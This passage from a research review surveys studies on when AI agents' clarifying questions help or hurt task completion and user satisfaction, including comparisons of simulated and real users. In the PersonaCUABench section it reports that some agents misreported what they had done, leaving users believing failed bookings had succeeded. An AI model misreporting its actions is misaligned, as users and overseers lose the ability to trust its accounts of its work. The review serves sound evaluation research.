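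Poor questions can leave people less satisfied than no question. In *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 89 people searched the web while the search page showed good, middling or poor questions. One task was to find information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue the person meant and listed five options. A middling one asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

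Zou and colleagues found that poor questions led to worse searches and lower satisfaction. When a good question followed a poor one, people still explored the results less than they otherwise did, but the good question restored some of the lost satisfaction. Showing only the good questions worked best, leading to better searches, higher satisfaction and shorter sessions. These results partly follow from the study's design, which defined a good question as one that was highly helpful for the task, but they do show that people don't simply ignore bad questions.

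*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), another large study, found that mid-quality questions were harmful too, and that people might be better off with no question in those cases. An assistant therefore shouldn't ask about an area just because the question is relevant. If it can't think of a good question, it may do better to state an assumption. Both studies tested questions in general, mostly ones about what a search meant, so they don't show how people react to one weak question in an otherwise good set.

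There is less evidence on how many questions are too many. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested an online system that asked people about products. They reported that people were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, far more than the two or three in most of the experiments above. But people may be willing to continue without enjoying it, and some of CARE's users had found its questions excessive. Some of the answers in the 2020 experiment were also wrong, so patient users aren't always reliable.

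## What questions do to task completion

People's ratings of an assistant's questions don't show whether the finished work is right. To measure that, researchers usually remove information from a complete task, as in *LHAW*, let an AI agent ask a simulated user for it, and score the result against the original requirements. They also run the agent on the complete task and on the shortened task without questions. The share of the loss that questions recover is then

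(score with questions − score without) / (score on the complete task − score without)

For example, an agent might succeed on 40% of tasks with full instructions, 20% with shortened instructions, and 35% with shortened instructions when it can ask questions. In this case, asking recovers three-quarters of the loss. In practice, asking often recovers part of the loss but seldom all of it, partly because agents fail to ask when they should and misuse the answers they get.

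### Missing goals, context and constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of removing different kinds of information. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a folder, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either unclear or missing. The goal is the result the user wants. Context is what the agent needs to produce it, such as which data source to trust, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do or look at. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is unclear, the request is for a suitable summary, and when the goal is missing, the request only identifies the file.

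Five models attempted every version with each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and carry out its actions. The table shows how many runs completed the task and how many obeyed its constraints. It also shows the estimated change, in percentage points, if the agents had received answers to their questions.

| Version of the request | Completed the task | Change with answers | Obeyed the constraints | Change with answers |
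|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | – | 98.7% | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | +6.6 | 94.3% | +0.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | +24.2 | 92.5% | +0.3 |
| Context unclear | 30.4% | +6.4 | 91.7% | +0.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | +9.6 | 91.9% | +0.7 |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3% | +1.1 | 46.6% | +4.2 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | +1.3 | 4.7% | +4.7 |

On average, answers about goals would have raised task completion by about 15 points, answers about context by about 8, and answers about constraints by about 1. Answers about constraints would have had a larger effect on compliance with those constraints, raising it by about 4.5 points.

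These are estimates because nobody answered the agents. Whenever an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the average result for the same model and harness on the full version of the task:

estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is the actual result, and F is the average result with full information. Suppose agents ask in 30% of runs and would complete 10% of those runs without an answer and 77% with full information. The estimated gain is 0.3 × (77 − 10), or about 20 percentage points.

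This method can overstate the benefit of the questions agents asked, because it counts even a question about the wrong detail as restoring everything. But it adds no benefit when they didn't ask, so the estimates depend heavily on how often they asked. When constraints were missing, no run both completed the task and obeyed the constraints. Adding answers raised the share that did both to only 3.2%, compared with 76.5% for the full request. This implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of those runs.

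An agent can finish the work without knowing the constraints, so nothing prompts it to ask about them. A traveller who forgets to say that their flights must be refundable, for instance, may get flights that suit them in every other way. The small gains for constraints therefore don't show that asking about them is useless. A list of areas might prompt the agent to ask, but Huang and colleagues didn't test one.

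Agents also asked more often with the NullClaw harness (in 26.6% of incomplete tasks) than with the other three harnesses (8.5% to 10.7%).

### Matching GPT-5 with fewer questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had a simulated user answer their agent's questions. Each task was a report of a software problem, and the agent succeeded if its code changes passed all the project's tests. The researchers sorted the information in these reports into six categories and had GPT-5 rewrite them with one to three categories missing. Across 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

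They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each category mattered. A category's Shapley value is the average change in predicted success when it is added to different combinations of the others. Error information, such as an error message, had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to make the change (0.098). A description of the correct behaviour had a value of 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

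The researchers conclude that the information people omit most often isn't always the most important. Their paper contradicts itself about whether error information or correct behaviour is missing more often, so the software version is a better example. It was missing from only 3% of the 112 very incomplete reports they examined but ranked third in importance.

A question counted as answerable if the answer was in the full report but not in the shortened one. "Which Python version?" is answerable, but the user would have to solve part of the problem to answer "What is the optimal version?" This measure only approximates what a real user could answer, since they may know more or less than they put in their report.

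CLARITI, the small model they trained on these findings, earned a reward that was the average of four scores:

- the share of its questions that the report didn't already answer;
- the share that weren't generic or repetitive;
- the share that the user could answer;
- the average importance of the information it asked for.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports from projects outside its training data. The same agent did the programming every time, and all questions came before it started work.

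| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, no reward for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI performed about as well as GPT-5, solving only three more tasks, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the loss from the missing information, compared with 69% for GPT-5. Its questions were no more likely to be answerable than GPT-5's. The main difference was that 26% were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

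Asking more questions can stop helping because the most useful ones have already been asked. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked more questions, the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The comparison is inconclusive because models may ask more when a report is harder to understand.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. Their evidence is that CLARITI barely helped when they trained it without the reward for answerability. But that version still did slightly better than asking no questions, and GPT-5 nano's questions helped much more, though about the same share were answerable. The results show that some sets of questions are nearly worthless, but they don't show that unanswerable questions do harm.

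An assistant may also fail to use a user's useful answers. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies producing the final answer after clarification as the remaining bottleneck in conversational question answering. The value calculation described earlier leaves this out because it assumes the assistant can make full use of what it learns.

### A test of the whole procedure

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole procedure of dividing a request into areas and asking about a few of them. Its 189 tasks involved writing formal specifications in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements that a computer can check. A specification defines what input a program may receive (its precondition) and what must be true of its output (its postcondition). The original task descriptions often left details open, such as how to handle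 ties.

The procedure had five steps:

1. An agent divided the task into a fixed frame consisting of its purpose, assumptions, relevant concepts, evidence from the request, and unresolved decisions.
2. It listed possible interpretations, such as different limits on the input or ways to treat unusual cases.
3. It chose which unresolved decisions to ask about, with a limit of either three or ten questions.
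4. A simulated developer answered each question in at most three sentences.
5. The agent wrote a fuller description in ordinary language, and a model turned it into Lean.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the agent and the developer. Four models wrote the Lean specifications from either the original description or the fuller one. The table shows how many specifications were valid Lean and passed the tests of their meaning.

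| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The procedure seemed to help when GPT-5.6 or Gemini wrote the Lean. With GPT-5.6 and up to three questions, 24 tasks went from failing to passing and 12 from passing to failing. But none of the changes in the table was statistically significant, and each setting was run only once. A limit of ten questions never gave a better overall result than a limit of three, although the agent asked an average of roughly seven questions instead of 2.6.

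With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a clearer description led to a worse result. After up to three questions, the model wrote valid Lean for 147 tasks, down from 162. Among the valid specifications, the share with the right meaning rose from 70% to 74%, but not enough to make up for the additional invalid ones. Most of the losses were in postconditions. The fuller description may have contained useful details that the model couldn't express correctly. Task difficulty doesn't explain when the procedure helped. With Claude Sonnet 5 and up to ten questions, for example, results improved on basic tasks and got worse on advanced ones.

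The simulated developer had the correct specification and the tests, so it was a better source of answers than most real developers would be. Even so, the gains were modest. Allaham and colleagues also didn't compare their agent with one that asked the same number of questions without first dividing up the task, so their results can't show whether this division made the questions better.

### When a completed task leaves the user dissatisfied

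All these tests count completing the original task as success, but users may want something slightly different. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 74 website tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer. A simulated user received each task and a profile, such as a retired person or a busy manager, and made the request in that person's words. Nine models attempted the tasks and could ask up to five questions. The simulated user then rated the result from 1 to 5.

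On average, agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions, but only 44% when given the users' versions. Even when an agent fully completed a task, these users gave the top rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the original instructions.

Users were sometimes also pleased with failed runs. In 56% of the failed runs on tasks that required an action, such as making a booking, the user believed that the agent had done what they asked. That fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. Some agents had misreported what they did. Others had stopped because the user wanted to review something first, which the automatic check counted as a failure. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went out. Two models prepared the offer and stopped. Both failed the check, but the user rated one 5 and the other 2.

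Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repetition was sensible because agents often asked for confirmation when a user wanted to review an action. But better questions would have solved only part of the problem. Of the runs that scored lower than those with the original instructions, 60% went wrong because the agent made a mistake when acting on what the user had said. Only 17% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. That share was 23% for older users and 6% for experts, so questions about omissions may help non-experts more.

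Li, Cao and colleagues also made one model, GPT-6 Astra, ask at least one question before every task. This didn't help with the users' versions of the instructions, where its score went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On the original instructions for tasks that required an action, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Only five tasks went from passing to failing and one from failing to passing, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In the five new failures, the simulated user had answered with a requirement that wasn't in the instructions, such as a year for which the website had no data. The model followed the answer and failed the check.

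A needless question can clearly do harm this way, though the test probably exaggerates the harm. A real traveller who says they are going in 2026 presumably means it, and an agent would be wrong to book 2025 because that year was in the original task. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of user in 806 tasks across six subjects. It scored 20 models separately on the task and on meeting the needs the simulated user expressed. A language model gave the second score, so it doesn't directly measure satisfaction.

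In health conversations, the task score measured how much of the relevant medical history the assistant covered. All 20 models scored higher with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried novice, by an average of 7 points. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs patients expressed but only 41.0 for covering their history, missing much of what they hadn't thought to mention.

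The pattern was the opposite in customer service. Customers who doubted themselves had the highest average task score of any group (78.7) but the lowest score for needs (37.1). They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records, but it could often resolve the request without checking.

In travel planning, assistants met 98% of the needs of sceptical users who wanted comparisons, but only 64% of the needs of users who wanted one brief recommendation and a chance to respond. Each kind of user combined several traits, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. In one conversation, a user wanted to keep a rental car provisional, but Gemini 3.7 recorded it as the final choice, which earned full marks for the task and none for the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and got full marks for both.

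### How simulated users differ from people

Unlike people, simulated users never run out of patience and answer readily. Even those that can end the conversation, as in PersonaChatBench, have no other demands on their time.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-Bench, the retail and airline test described earlier, with 451 people. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, at up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role.

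People also gave less information at once than simulated customers did. A real customer might start by asking for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated one gave a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. Tests with simulated customers may therefore underestimate the value of clarifying questions, because a customer who volunteers everything leaves little to ask about. They may also overestimate it if researchers remove information from a request and the simulated user then supplies it perfectly.

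Simulated users also judge the result poorly. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for how human it seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower ratings for completing the task. The automatic check often disagreed with people too. People considered 71% of the runs that failed the check successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can't see every change in a shop's database, and some of τ-Bench's tasks have known faults, so neither people's judgments nor the check is always right. In PersonaCUABench, two human annotators exactly matched the simulated user's rating only about 37% of the time, although they were usually within one point.

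*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) tested retail tasks from τ-Bench with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When working with Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times with a simulated user. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time. Some of this gap would probably appear even with a perfect simulation, because five failures in a row may be partly bad luck.

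Their evidence on why conversations failed is more relevant to clarifying questions. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, but 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood the task, gave ambiguous information or followed only some of the instructions. A good question might catch some of these problems, but an agent that practises only with simulated users will meet them less often.

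Results also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with one style of simulated user would miss this difference. In a separate comparison, changing only the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%, a larger difference than any gain in *Eliciting Specifications*.

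Researchers have tried to make simulated users less ideal. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes users who answer vaguely, go off topic or refuse to answer. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its users on types found in real programming conversations, including people who make vague requests and others who change their minds. Such users make a test harder but not necessarily more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

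Few experiments have measured task completion with real people who could stop answering whenever they liked. The photograph experiment described earlier is an exception.
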